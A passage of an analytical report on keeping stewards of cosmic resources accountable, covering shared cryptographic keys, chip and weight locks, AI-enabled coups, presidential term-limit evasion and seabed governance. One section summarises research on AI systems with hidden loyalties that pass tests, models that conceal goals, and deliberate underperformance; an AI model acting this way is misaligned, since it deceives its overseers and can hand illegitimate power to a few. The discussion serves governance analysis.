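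Over thirty years, a thief might still collect shares one at a time. The holders can guard against this by periodically renewing their shares, using a new polynomial with the same secret. Adding 4x + x² to the polynomial above changes the shares to 15, 14 and 2, which still combine to 45 − 42 + 2 = 5. A thief who combined the old first share with the new second and third would get 30 − 42 + 2 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17, not 5. To succeed, the thief must collect enough shares between two renewals.

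Renewing the shares doesn't protect against people who leave and secretly keep their old ones. Three former holders whose shares came from the same polynomial could still rebuild the key. If the council's members change every year, thirty groups would each have held enough shares to act by the end of the mandate. The council's machines would therefore need to accept an entirely new key at each handover and stop accepting the old one.

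### Collusion and deadlock

If an action needs k of n keys, k dishonest holders can misuse the power. The power freezes when n − k + 1 holders refuse or lose their keys, because only k − 1 are left. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k by one means that collusion takes one more holder and deadlock takes one fewer.

In the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election, decrypting the result required all three trustees' keys, so that no two could collude. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, who had helped to invent threshold cryptography, lost his key, and nobody could recover the result. The association decided to rerun the election with a threshold of two out of three, which survives one lost key but lets any two trustees collude.

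In a council of nine with a threshold of six, six members can misuse the power and four can freeze it. A bare majority that wanted to send probes "to protect" the resources would be one key short. If a fifth of the lottery pool is again for sale to one buyer, the figures are:

| Keys needed, of nine | Refusals that freeze the power | Chance that the buyer can act | Chance that the buyer can block |
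|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.00005% | 87% |

The best threshold depends on what happens when too few keyholders agree to act. The threshold for sending probes to the stars can be high, because a deadlock leaves the stars as they were. Intercepting a rival's probe needs a lower threshold, because a deadlock lets the probe through. A treaty could require eight keys for a launch and five for an interception.

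An unusable key has the same effect as a steward's refusal to sign. If each key had a 2 per cent chance every year of becoming unusable and nobody replaced it, a six-of-nine council would have about a 65 per cent chance of losing four or more keys in thirty years, leaving too few to act. Replacing lost keys once a year would cut that chance to about 0.06 per cent. The replacement procedure would need as much protection as the keys, since whoever runs it could issue extra ones.

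These figures also hold only if the key holders decide independently. Suppose nine governments hold the keys, four of them in one military alliance and three in another. The larger alliance can then block the council by itself, and it needs only two more governments to reach six keys. Keys held by allies should count as one key, as should keys whose holders share an employer or live under a government that can order them to sign. A treaty's drafters should therefore find the smallest number of independent decision-makers who together hold six keys.

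### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, is a well-documented example of shared control over a key. One master key is used to authenticate the top level of the system, and a thief who had it could forge entries that computers around the world would accept as genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the key at guarded sites in California and Virginia and uses it at ceremonies about four times a year.

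IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to insert their credentials before the devices holding the key will work. Recovering the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares. The holders must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that runs the operation, or Verisign, which maintains the top-level file. Each person with a recovery share must prove once a year that they still have it.

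Outsiders can check much of what happens. After the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA published the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the machines' logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system (*Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026).

Two emergencies in 2020 tested the arrangement. In February a malfunctioning safe delayed the ceremony by four days, and slides from ICANN (2020) mention concern about finishing before the volunteers had to fly home. Then the pandemic stopped the key-holders from travelling. Damas (2020) described the least desirable but most likely plan, in which staff in California, possibly with a locksmith, would force open the deposit boxes that held the outsiders' credentials. In the end, four outsiders passed their credentials to staff who acted for them (Kühne, 2020). ICANN streamed the ceremony online and produced nine months of signatures instead of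 three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

The outsiders' credentials had thus passed to employees of the organisation that the outsiders were there to check. Nobody seems to have misused them, and ICANN's board had approved the change in public. But the ceremonies protect mainly against secret misuse. An organisation that owns the building and can call a locksmith can get past the keys if it doesn't mind people knowing. The PIN would not stop it, since the published policy sets 11223344 for every card. A council that planned to overstay its mandate would be acting openly, so its interceptors would have to be kept in a building that someone else owns.

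### Nuclear weapons

The US armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The two-person rule restrains the officers but not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. If the council applied the same rule to its interceptor crews, it could still order a launch on its own. To prevent this, the treaty would need a second lock that the council did not control.

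Two allies came closer to this when Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement from the late 1950s until 1963. British crews operated the missiles and an American officer held the key that armed the warheads, so neither country could launch without the other. When American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in 1983, Britain had no key of its own. Critics wanted a physical veto, but the government relied on an understanding, never tested in a crisis, that the two countries would decide jointly.

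A lock also has to be harder to overcome than the person guarding it. In 1960, members of a US congressional committee touring bases in Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. The visit helped persuade the Kennedy administration to fit the weapons with coded locks, so that an ally who seized a bomb could not easily use it.

### Thefts from shared wallets

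Cryptocurrency firms use shared keys more than almost anyone, and thieves have tried harder to defeat them there than elsewhere. Many keep their money in multi-signature wallets, which release it only after several people or machines approve.

Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, required five of nine signatures for a withdrawal. Ronin's *Community Alert* explains that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine signing machines, and that the attacker gained control of those and a fifth run by Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. On 23 March 2022 the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-pegged tokens, together worth roughly $600 million. Two organisations ran enough machines to approve a withdrawal, so the five-signature rule did not require five independent parties to agree. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a customer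 could not withdraw money.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.46 billion on 21 February 2025. Its wallet needed at least three signers, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). All of them approved what looked like a routine transfer but was something else. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they signed without checking the full details on the separate devices that held their keys. The FBI blamed North Korea. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record until October 2026, when thieves took $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance, according to CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026). Nobody has publicly traced the Binance theft to a failure of shared keys.

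Raising the threshold would have helped Ronin only if the extra keys had belonged to other organisations. It would probably not have helped Bybit, since nine people shown the same false screen would have signed as readily as three. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends delaying large withdrawals and checking transactions by a separate route. The council could adopt both measures by making every launch wait thirty days after the last signature and having each key-holder check the order on equipment the council had not supplied.

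### What a key could guard

Nobody can lock a star, so shared keys would have to guard something near Earth that people need in order to reach one.

Launch authority is the obvious power to place under shared keys, but a key controls only machines built to check for it. The council's own probes and interceptors could require six signatures to launch, but that would not stop a rival's rocket. If fast probes turned out to need enormous fixed launchers, governments could lock those more easily than rockets, because there would be few of them and they would be hard to hide.

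Shared keys could also govern the craft after departure. If uncrewed probes could take orders from Earth, as 80,000 Hours suggests, a threshold signature could require a set number of keyholders to sign each order. The probe would need only the public key to check signatures, so taking it apart would not reveal the signing key. But keyholders who could recall a probe might also be able to redirect it, so the designers would have to limit what a signed order can make it do.

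Shared keys could also control the AI systems that might design the probes and replace the council's staff. A trained system consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers, and encrypting them would make it unusable without a key. But weights are easy to copy, and a council that obtained an unlocked copy would no longer need the key-holders. The large computing clusters that train and run such systems are harder to copy, and they use too much power to hide easily.

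Command over robots may matter most, because a council with obedient robots would not need human guards or technicians. Any order to use force could require six signatures. But a robot that had to wait for six people during an attack would be of little use, so its designers would be tempted to add standing permissions, which can defeat the six-signature rule. According to CoinGape, a thief took $6.45 million from a shared wallet in November 2026 without breaking its multi-signature rule, by abusing a feature that lets owners authorize a single key to make some payments alone.

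### Shared control of AI chips and weights

Most of the work on locks of this kind concerns AI chips and is meant to help verify treaties or regulate AI developers. It does not discuss cosmic resources. The designs would matter to the council because a steward who relied on locked chips would depend on whoever could unlock them.

Licences are the simplest design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cryptographic licences that unlock a set amount of computation. When a licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. Ansari's survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compares one version to a product Intel already sells, which lets customers pay to switch on processor features. Another version, which exists only on paper, would scatter about 10,000 tiny security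 circuits over the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of a leading AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need between eighteen months and four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely.

A licence becomes a shared key when several parties have to sign it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a system that would enforce agreed rules on the chips themselves. In the version Ansari describes, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, and attempts to break in destroy the secrets inside. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled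 Guarantees* (2025), proposes letting the rules change only when enough of the stakeholders named in advance authorise it.

The system in that report also allows updates to change the rules for accepting later updates. A quorum of six could use this power to lower the threshold to one, or to remove the three holders who voted against it. A treaty would need a much higher threshold for changing the threshold itself. Ansari considers the system technically plausible but says it still has no working prototype.

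*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers can test the model, but nobody can run it elsewhere until an oversight body grants a key. If nine bodies each held a share of that key, none could release the model alone. Some AI chips can already protect code and data from the computer's owner, but Ansari found that this protection did not yet cover the large groups of chips that train the most capable models.

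Companies already use a basic form of shared control internally. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model. Both would work for Anthropic, so the rule guards against a thief or a disloyal employee but does not bind the company.

Several proposals go further and would require several governments to sign before a large training run could start. Ansari rates this idea "speculative" because no prototype exists, and compares it to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how they would store their keys or what would happen if one of them did not respond. Many governments would refuse to buy chips that foreigners could switch off. Dividing control of the switch among rival states might reassure them, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

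### Rebuilding the capability and checking the order

A lock restrains a steward only until the steward can build an unlocked replacement. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals, while Moscow kept the launch codes. But Ukraine also had the factories and engineers that had built many of the Soviet missiles, and Western officials worried that it could eventually install its own controls. Ukraine gave up the weapons by 1996 under a negotiated settlement, so the locks needed to work for only a few years.

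For AI chips, the time may be getting shorter. Locks are practical now because very few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may fade in about the time it would take to develop and deploy the locks. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents, though the most capable models are far larger. A council whose AI could design chips and run factories might build its own cluster without locks. If that took two years, other governments would have two years to react after the key-holders refused, provided that someone was monitoring the construction.

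The key-holders must also be able to tell what they are approving. Each could compute a short digital fingerprint of the launch order on a private device and compare it with the others' before signing. This would have exposed the kind of false screen that fooled Bybit's signers, as long as the devices were sound. But matching fingerprints show only that all nine have the same file, not whether a "scientific" probe carries instructions to settle the star system when it arrives.

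The software for a probe that can build a settlement might run to billions of lines, so the key holders would need AI to read it. If only the council had an AI able to do so, six signatures would provide no check beyond the council's own assurance. Honest holders could refuse to sign anything they could not check for themselves, but four such refusals would also prevent the use of interceptors when a real rival launched.

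## The view that only outside power binds stewards

Deadlines, lotteries, locks and court orders need somebody who can act when a steward ignores them. Sceptics conclude that other people's power is the only real restraint on a steward. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that covenants without the sword are only words, and several of the cases so far support him. South Africa stayed in Namibia long after the International Court of Justice declared its presence illegal, Muldoon gave in because his deputy could have had him dismissed, and the Athenian Council left when armed men ordered it to.

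Outside power can come from subordinates who refuse to obey, as well as from a bigger army. David Hume argued in 1741 that the people always outnumber their rulers, so even a despot depends on the good opinion of his soldiers. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB commandos who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. An expiry date on a steward's mandate helps because every clerk and soldier knows at the same moment that they may stop obeying, but this works only while the steward still needs them.

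### How AI could remove the people who refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen without those people. They consider AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could run robots that replace soldiers. They describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize a state.

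The most visible route is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a standoff with a rival. The head of state is commander-in-chief and insists that the robots take his orders. Their developers train them to follow both him and the law, without making clear which comes first, so in some circumstances they will carry out an illegal order. Interceptors designed to "obey the council" would have the same gap, which would matter if the thirty years ran out and the council claimed that its mandate had not ended.

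An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it, and passes its tests, but secretly works for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do the company's research, its chief executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after, until one of these systems designs robots for the army. If the army inspected the robots only when it bought them, it might not detect the loyalty. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but these deceptions are crude. It would currently be very hard to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent system without colleagues noticing, though it would get easier as AI replaced those colleagues.

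The council of nine would face this danger from its suppliers. Even if all nine members were honest and kept their keys safe, the company that wrote the interceptors' software could have left itself a way around the signatures.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI systems is dangerous even if no army uses robots. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build these systems, and a government might merge those companies into one project. Executives inside a project could keep the best systems for themselves, citing security. They might then hack military equipment, get better political advice than their opponents, or secretly build their own weapons. Today a private army takes many people a long time to build, so others notice and stop it. AI-run factories could work faster, with no employees to raise the alarm. A council member with such access might find a flaw in the interceptors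 that no other expert could see.

These routes also reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access could give a system a hidden loyalty that auditors with weaker tools would miss, and a system with such a loyalty could deliberately perform badly for everyone else.

Many of the report's worst scenarios depend on one project being well ahead of the rest. If several projects stay roughly level, the danger is smaller but, according to the report, still serious.

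### Several suppliers, shared access and more than one overseer

Some of the report's remedies would train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Most of the others would keep more people in a position to resist. The report recommends that governments use AI from several independent companies when they develop military systems, and ensure that no single person commands enough of those systems to stage a coup. It would share AI that is good at general planning with the public or, if that is too dangerous, at least with company staff, auditors, and the executive and legislative branches. Companies would disclose what their systems can do, what rules those systems follow and how the companies use their computing power. Both the executive and the legislature would hire people able to understand these disclosures.

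Suppose three companies each build a third of the council's interceptors. A hidden loyalty in one company's software would affect only a third of them, but that might be enough for a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If the three companies used the same AI system to write their software, all the interceptors could also share a flaw. As with shared keys, the suppliers' independence matters more than their number.

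A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these protections first. Forethought replies that some are hard for one person to remove, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone and people who benefit from disclosure would fight to keep it. It adds that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This second argument fits the council better, because its members would probably not set out to steal a galaxy but might talk themselves into keeping one if nobody could stop them.

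### What compels AI companies to accept outside checks

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. A company can break such a promise by sending the evaluators away, and its main reason to keep it is that customers, staff and rivals would notice if it didn't.

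On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Donald Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor may therefore find a breach that nobody has the power to make the company fix. The government could press a company in other ways, for example by cancelling contracts or accusing it of deceiving consumers, but only if it chose to, and nobody could count on that if officials were using the company's AI to keep themselves in power. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general imposed on OpenAI in 2025 are firmer, because a public official can go to court over them.

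### Strong enough to guard, too strong to control

The economist Barry Weingast observed in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Stewards of cosmic resources pose a more extreme version of this problem. A council must be able to stop rivals' probes to protect the resources, but if it can stop every probe, it has little reason to obey a court.

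Writers on the long reflection call it a paradox that humanity, to keep the future's options open, may have to create powers that could close them. The more anyone stands to gain by breaking the moratorium, the harsher enforcement has to be, and the harder it is to combine with the open debate that the reflection is for. People will be tempted to leave the agreement early if they expect a police state, or if they expect enforcement to be too weak to stop others.

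The gap can be narrow. Let the combined strength of all states be 1, the strongest state's share L, and the council's strength C. The council can stop the strongest state only if C is greater than L. But the strongest state might win the council over, and the other states can resist the two together only if C + L is less than 1 − L. Both conditions can hold only if L is less than a third. If the strongest state has a quarter of the total, the council needs more than a quarter and less than a half. If it has 40 per cent, no value of C meets both conditions. The real gap is narrower, since the other states would rarely all act together, though nuclear weapons let a weaker state deter a stronger one from some things.

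L may change over time. Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the rest without fighting them depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets bigger, which could happen if AI systems build more AI systems and factories. Suppose one country has 30 per cent of the world's economy and seven others have 10 per cent each. If all grow at the same steady rate, their shares never change. Now suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and the countries don't trade. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, each of the others has grown by only about 43 per cent, and the leader's share has risen to 75 per cent. If the seven had combined their economies at the start, they would have outgrown the leader. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the others work together early and on how strongly size speeds up growth, and nobody knows how strong that effect is.

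A leading country could also shut its rivals out of space. Rockets are easy to see as they climb, so a country with enough interceptors in orbit could block everyone else's launches. If countries are competing for sunlight, collectors close to the Sun would shade any that rivals later built farther out. Sceptics reply that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that a project larger than the Apollo programme would be hard to hide. But a treaty that gave the council interceptors would deliberately give it the power to block launches.

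### The International Seabed Authority, a steward without force

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has the opposite weakness. It regulates mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which is the common heritage of humankind under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The International Seabed Authority (2025) describes itself as the custodian of this heritage, which makes it one of the closest existing parallels to the council of nine. A specialised court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, hears cases about mining, and the ISA has 171 member states plus the European Union, but it has no navy.

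The ISA also works slowly. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that ISA members began work on a mining code in 2000 and will still be negotiating the rules for commercial mining in 2027. Until they finish, the ISA grants contracts only for exploration. Some governments are content to wait, and 46 countries have called for a halt or a slowdown because mining could damage the sea floor.

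The United States never ratified the convention and attends the ISA only as an observer. It still relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure while governments negotiated the convention. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters, and within days a new American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one.

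Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's secretary-general, replied that no state may mine there outside the convention, even one that never ratified it, according to eNCA's *UN body warns over Trump's deep-sea mining order*. The American government says seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas that its companies may exercise as long as they show reasonable regard for other states. The European Commission also disputes the legal basis for mining under American permits.

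### Where the American permits stand

No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. The Metals Company wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico rich in metal-bearing nodules. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the American permits, began accepting a single application for both exploration and mining. The company filed one the next day (The Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026).

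NOAA has moved its expected decision on whether to certify the application from the end of October to mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Certification would mean the company had shown it has the money, equipment and skill for the job. NOAA would still have to carry out an environmental review, take public comments on it and make a final decision before it could allow mining. The company expects the process to end by the first quarter of 2027. A NOAA official, Erik Noble, promised the industry a first mining permit within twelve months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

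NOAA certified a separate application, for exploration only, in May 2026. Two conservation groups sued over it on 30 September, accusing the agency of not letting the public see the relevant documents, including studies of the environmental effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

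Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that companies hold or have applied for American rights to an area of the zone about half as large as the area the ISA has already designated there for mining. Some of these claims overlap with ISA contracts, and others with areas the ISA has reserved for future mining and the benefit of developing countries.

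The ISA has its most direct hold on The Metals Company through two of the firm's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, which have ISA exploration contracts in the same zone. The ISA's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the two subsidiaries took the ISA to court. On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, in its first contentious case, unanimously ordered the ISA to give the companies the information they had asked for and to treat them fairly during the inquiry (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026). The Chamber has not yet ruled on the dispute itself. Two days after the order, the council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's contract for five years, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but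 extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the council had found the subsidiary met all the criteria for renewal.

So the company can pursue an American permit and keep its ISA contract. The court has properly restrained the steward, but it has no jurisdiction over the United States. ISA members agreed unanimously in July that only the ISA may regulate mining in the Area, and discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on activities outside the convention, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. An opinion would not stop a mining ship, just as the 1950 opinion on South West Africa did not stop apartheid there.

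Markets may do more to restrain seabed miners. Carvalho has warned that ore without an ISA licence will be hard to sell (The Maritime Executive, *ISA chief warns that unlicensed deep sea mining ores will be hard*). A mining company needs ports, processing plants and buyers, and other countries can deny it theirs. The 1980 Act also lets people with a legal interest at stake sue over permits in American courts. These pressures might make seabed mining unprofitable, but they would not help the council, since a probe that builds a settlement from local material needs no customers on Earth.

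The comparison is also inexact because the United States made no promise to the ISA, whereas it has ratified the Outer Space Treaty, which bans national appropriation. But a treaty creating a council would be a new agreement, and the countries best able to launch could stay out of it.

### Racing, misuse and partition

If only outside power binds stewards, the obvious answer is to make sure that many governments and companies have advanced AI. Critics object that this would also give advanced AI to more people who might design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Close competitors also have less time for safety tests, because they could lose the lead by delaying a few months. A single project with a long lead could delay without losing it, which is one reason some people want one.

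Forethought accepts part of this objection. It would avoid a single government project unless one proved necessary to reduce other dangers, and it doesn't propose to publish everything. It would give many people planning ability. Before widely deploying AI that can hack, companies and governments would use it to repair critical systems, overseen by several supervisors. Weapons research would need substantial government oversight. This allows more people to check a powerful system than can misuse it, provided the supervisors' own AI is good enough to help them understand what they see.

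The trade-off is harder in space because a government with the factories and rockets to stop a rogue council could probably also launch its own probes, and one launch might be enough to take a star system permanently. Each government able to restrain the council is therefore another that someone has to watch.

Rivals who can check each other might instead divide the resources between them. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands and shared out lands that neither had seen, without consulting the people who lived there. Two leading space powers could similarly split the galaxy, and the strongest countries on Earth would enforce the partition. The balance between them would protect each from the other but do nothing for smaller countries or people not yet born. Smaller countries could resist only if they had something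 the leaders needed, as the members of Intelsat did.

The Outer Space Treaty is a more hopeful precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up any claim to the Moon two years before anyone walked on it, when either might have got there first. But they sacrificed little, because nobody had a use for lunar land.

### Deals before anyone knows who will win

That precedent suggests governments should agree on limits while they are uncertain who will come out ahead. Forethought's coup report argues that even powerful leaders should want strong protections, since any of them might be the victim of someone else's coup. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* extends the idea to sharing resources and compares such deals to insurance, where a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only if they sign it before lightning strikes.

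For example, suppose two powers are competing for all the resources beyond Earth, and each values its share by the square root of its size, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each values that chance as much as a guaranteed quarter. Any division that gives both sides more than a quarter makes both better off, which leaves half of the resources to bargain over. If one side becomes 90 per cent likely to win, it will refuse anything below 81 per cent, while its rival would settle for 1 per cent. That leaves only 18 per cent to bargain over, and nothing once the winner is certain.

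The example assumes that both sides dislike risk. A government that valued the last galaxy as much as the first would gain from such a deal only by avoiding a war. Some of the people who care most about cosmic resources value them this way, because they want as many good lives as possible.

Uncertainty about ethics can also make a deal possible. One party might accept less influence if its moral view turns out to be wrong in exchange for more if it turns out to be right. Forethought suggests that a trusted AI system could eventually decide which view is right, but both sides would have to accept its verdict on questions people have argued over for millennia.

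Early deals seem to conflict with the long reflection, since they settle shares before people are wise enough to choose them. Forethought accepts the danger and proposes guardrails. The parties would have to show that they understood the terms, they could stake only a capped fraction of future resources, and deals that were clearly misconceived when made could be cancelled. Somebody would have to judge which deals those were, and a winner who disliked the terms would have an incentive to call them misconceived.

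A reader's comment under the essay raises the sceptics' objection that many stronger parties in history broke their agreements once they could. Forethought expects that treaties between major powers would need AI-enabled monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring would show that the winner had broken the treaty, but enforcement would still need someone able to stop the winner.

A better deal would give each side something it could use before the contest ended. Each power could let the other inspect its launch sites, hold keys to its probes and use AI as capable as its own, instead of promising it 40 per cent of the stars. These measures would postpone any decision about who gets which stars, so they suit the reflection better than fixed shares do. They would share control, like Britain's dual-key missiles, rather than divide territory like the Treaty of Tordesillas. But a government that expects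 to pull ahead will be reluctant to agree to them, and inspections and keys may lose their value if the leader can build new sites and probes without them.

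## Do holders of temporary power give it back?

People have held time-limited power for about 2,500 years. Some kept it after their terms ended, and others left on time even though they could probably have stayed. None of them guarded anything as remote as another star, but their record is the closest evidence of what the council of nine would do when its thirty years end.

### Rome's six-month dictators

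The Roman Republic created the temporary office of dictator for emergencies around 500 BCE. One of the two consuls, the elected heads of state, appointed the dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, for a specific job such as winning a war or holding an election. The dictator outranked every other official but had to resign when the job was done, or after six months at the latest. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BCE, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

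Rome appointed roughly eighty dictators over three centuries, and the surviving histories record none who refused to step down. If each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all eighty would step down was less than 2 per cent. Livy and the other historians wrote long after the early dictators and probably embellished the stories, but the pattern still needs an explanation.

Roman dictators gave up power partly because they had little means of keeping it. Their soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home after the campaign. The consuls remained in office, ready to take over again, and the dictator came from a small circle of families who took turns in high office. Other officials could also resist him. In 363 BCE Lucius Manlius became dictator solely to hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall, a rite meant to end a plague. He tried to raise an army instead, but the tribunes,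 whom ordinary citizens elected to protect them, united against him and he resigned.

Rome appointed no dictators between 202 BCE and 82 BCE, when Sulla revived the office. By then, generals led long campaigns overseas, and their soldiers relied on them for land and loot. Sulla had just captured Rome with such an army, and he became dictator with no time limit. But he resigned within about three years, after settling thousands of his veterans on confiscated land, where they could protect him. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years and then, early in 44 BCE, for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony abolished the office.

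Rome's six-month limit on dictators worked while soldiers were loyal to the city rather than to their commander. Interceptors that took orders only from the council would be more like Sulla's army, which followed him against Rome, than like Cincinnatus's.

### Presidents who reach their term limits

Modern presidents offer a larger sample and better records. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose final terms were due to expire between 2000 and mid-2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their final term tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

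The researchers found sixty attempts, forty of which succeeded. The presidents all changed the constitution or found a way around it, and none simply ignored it. The Medici did something similar when they kept Florence's lottery but took control of the bags from which names were drawn. The table sorts the attempts by each president's main method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
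| Persuading courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Postponing the election | 3 | 3 |

Constitutional amendments to let leaders run again fail fairly often because they need large majorities and give opponents something visible to organise against. Versteeg and colleagues found that popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters set fire to the parliament building on the day it was due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled the country.

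Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop a president from overstaying, when it refused Álvaro Uribe a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts contributed to about 30 per cent of the successful overstays, for example by ruling that a new constitution had reset the count of terms.

Presidents still try to stay in office beyond their terms. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a report for the democracy organisation Freedom House, counted at least 36 countries whose current head of state had changed the rules on term limits or benefited from a change. The success rate can't be worked out from this count, because most presidents who tried and failed have left office and so aren't included. The report describes two failed attempts. In Senegal in 2024, the Constitutional Council blocked President Macky Sall's postponement of the election amid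 strong public protest, and the vote took place the next month. In Indonesia, powerful figures in Joko Widodo's own coalition stopped him from seeking a third term.

If a third of presidents try to stay and two-thirds of those succeed, about two in nine overstay. Not all of the others left willingly. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew it would not work. The figures reasonably count him as a president who left on time. The data therefore show how often presidents leave, but not how many would leave if nobody could stop them from staying, which matters more for the council.

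How a limit is written seems to affect whether leaders obey it. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, argue that term limits are relatively easy to enforce because they are so clear. That favours a fixed date for the council over a mandate that lasts "until the reflection is complete". Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians obey a limit more readily if it forces them out only for a while, since they can hope to return. Vladimir Putin gave up little by obeying such a limit in 2008, because he became prime minister, left an ally in the presidency and took it back in 2012.

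Removing only the incumbent can still change which party governs. In sub-Saharan Africa, the opposition has been most likely to win power in elections without an incumbent on the ballot, according to Journal of Democracy's *Term limits and incumbency*.

### Interim governments and their deadlines

Unlike an elected president, who starts with rules that everyone knows, an interim government often takes office because the rules have collapsed. Buril (2026), in *Between Breakdown and the Ballot*, a report for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, counted at least a dozen countries under transitional governments at the end of 2025. Such governments typically get six to eighteen months to prepare an election.

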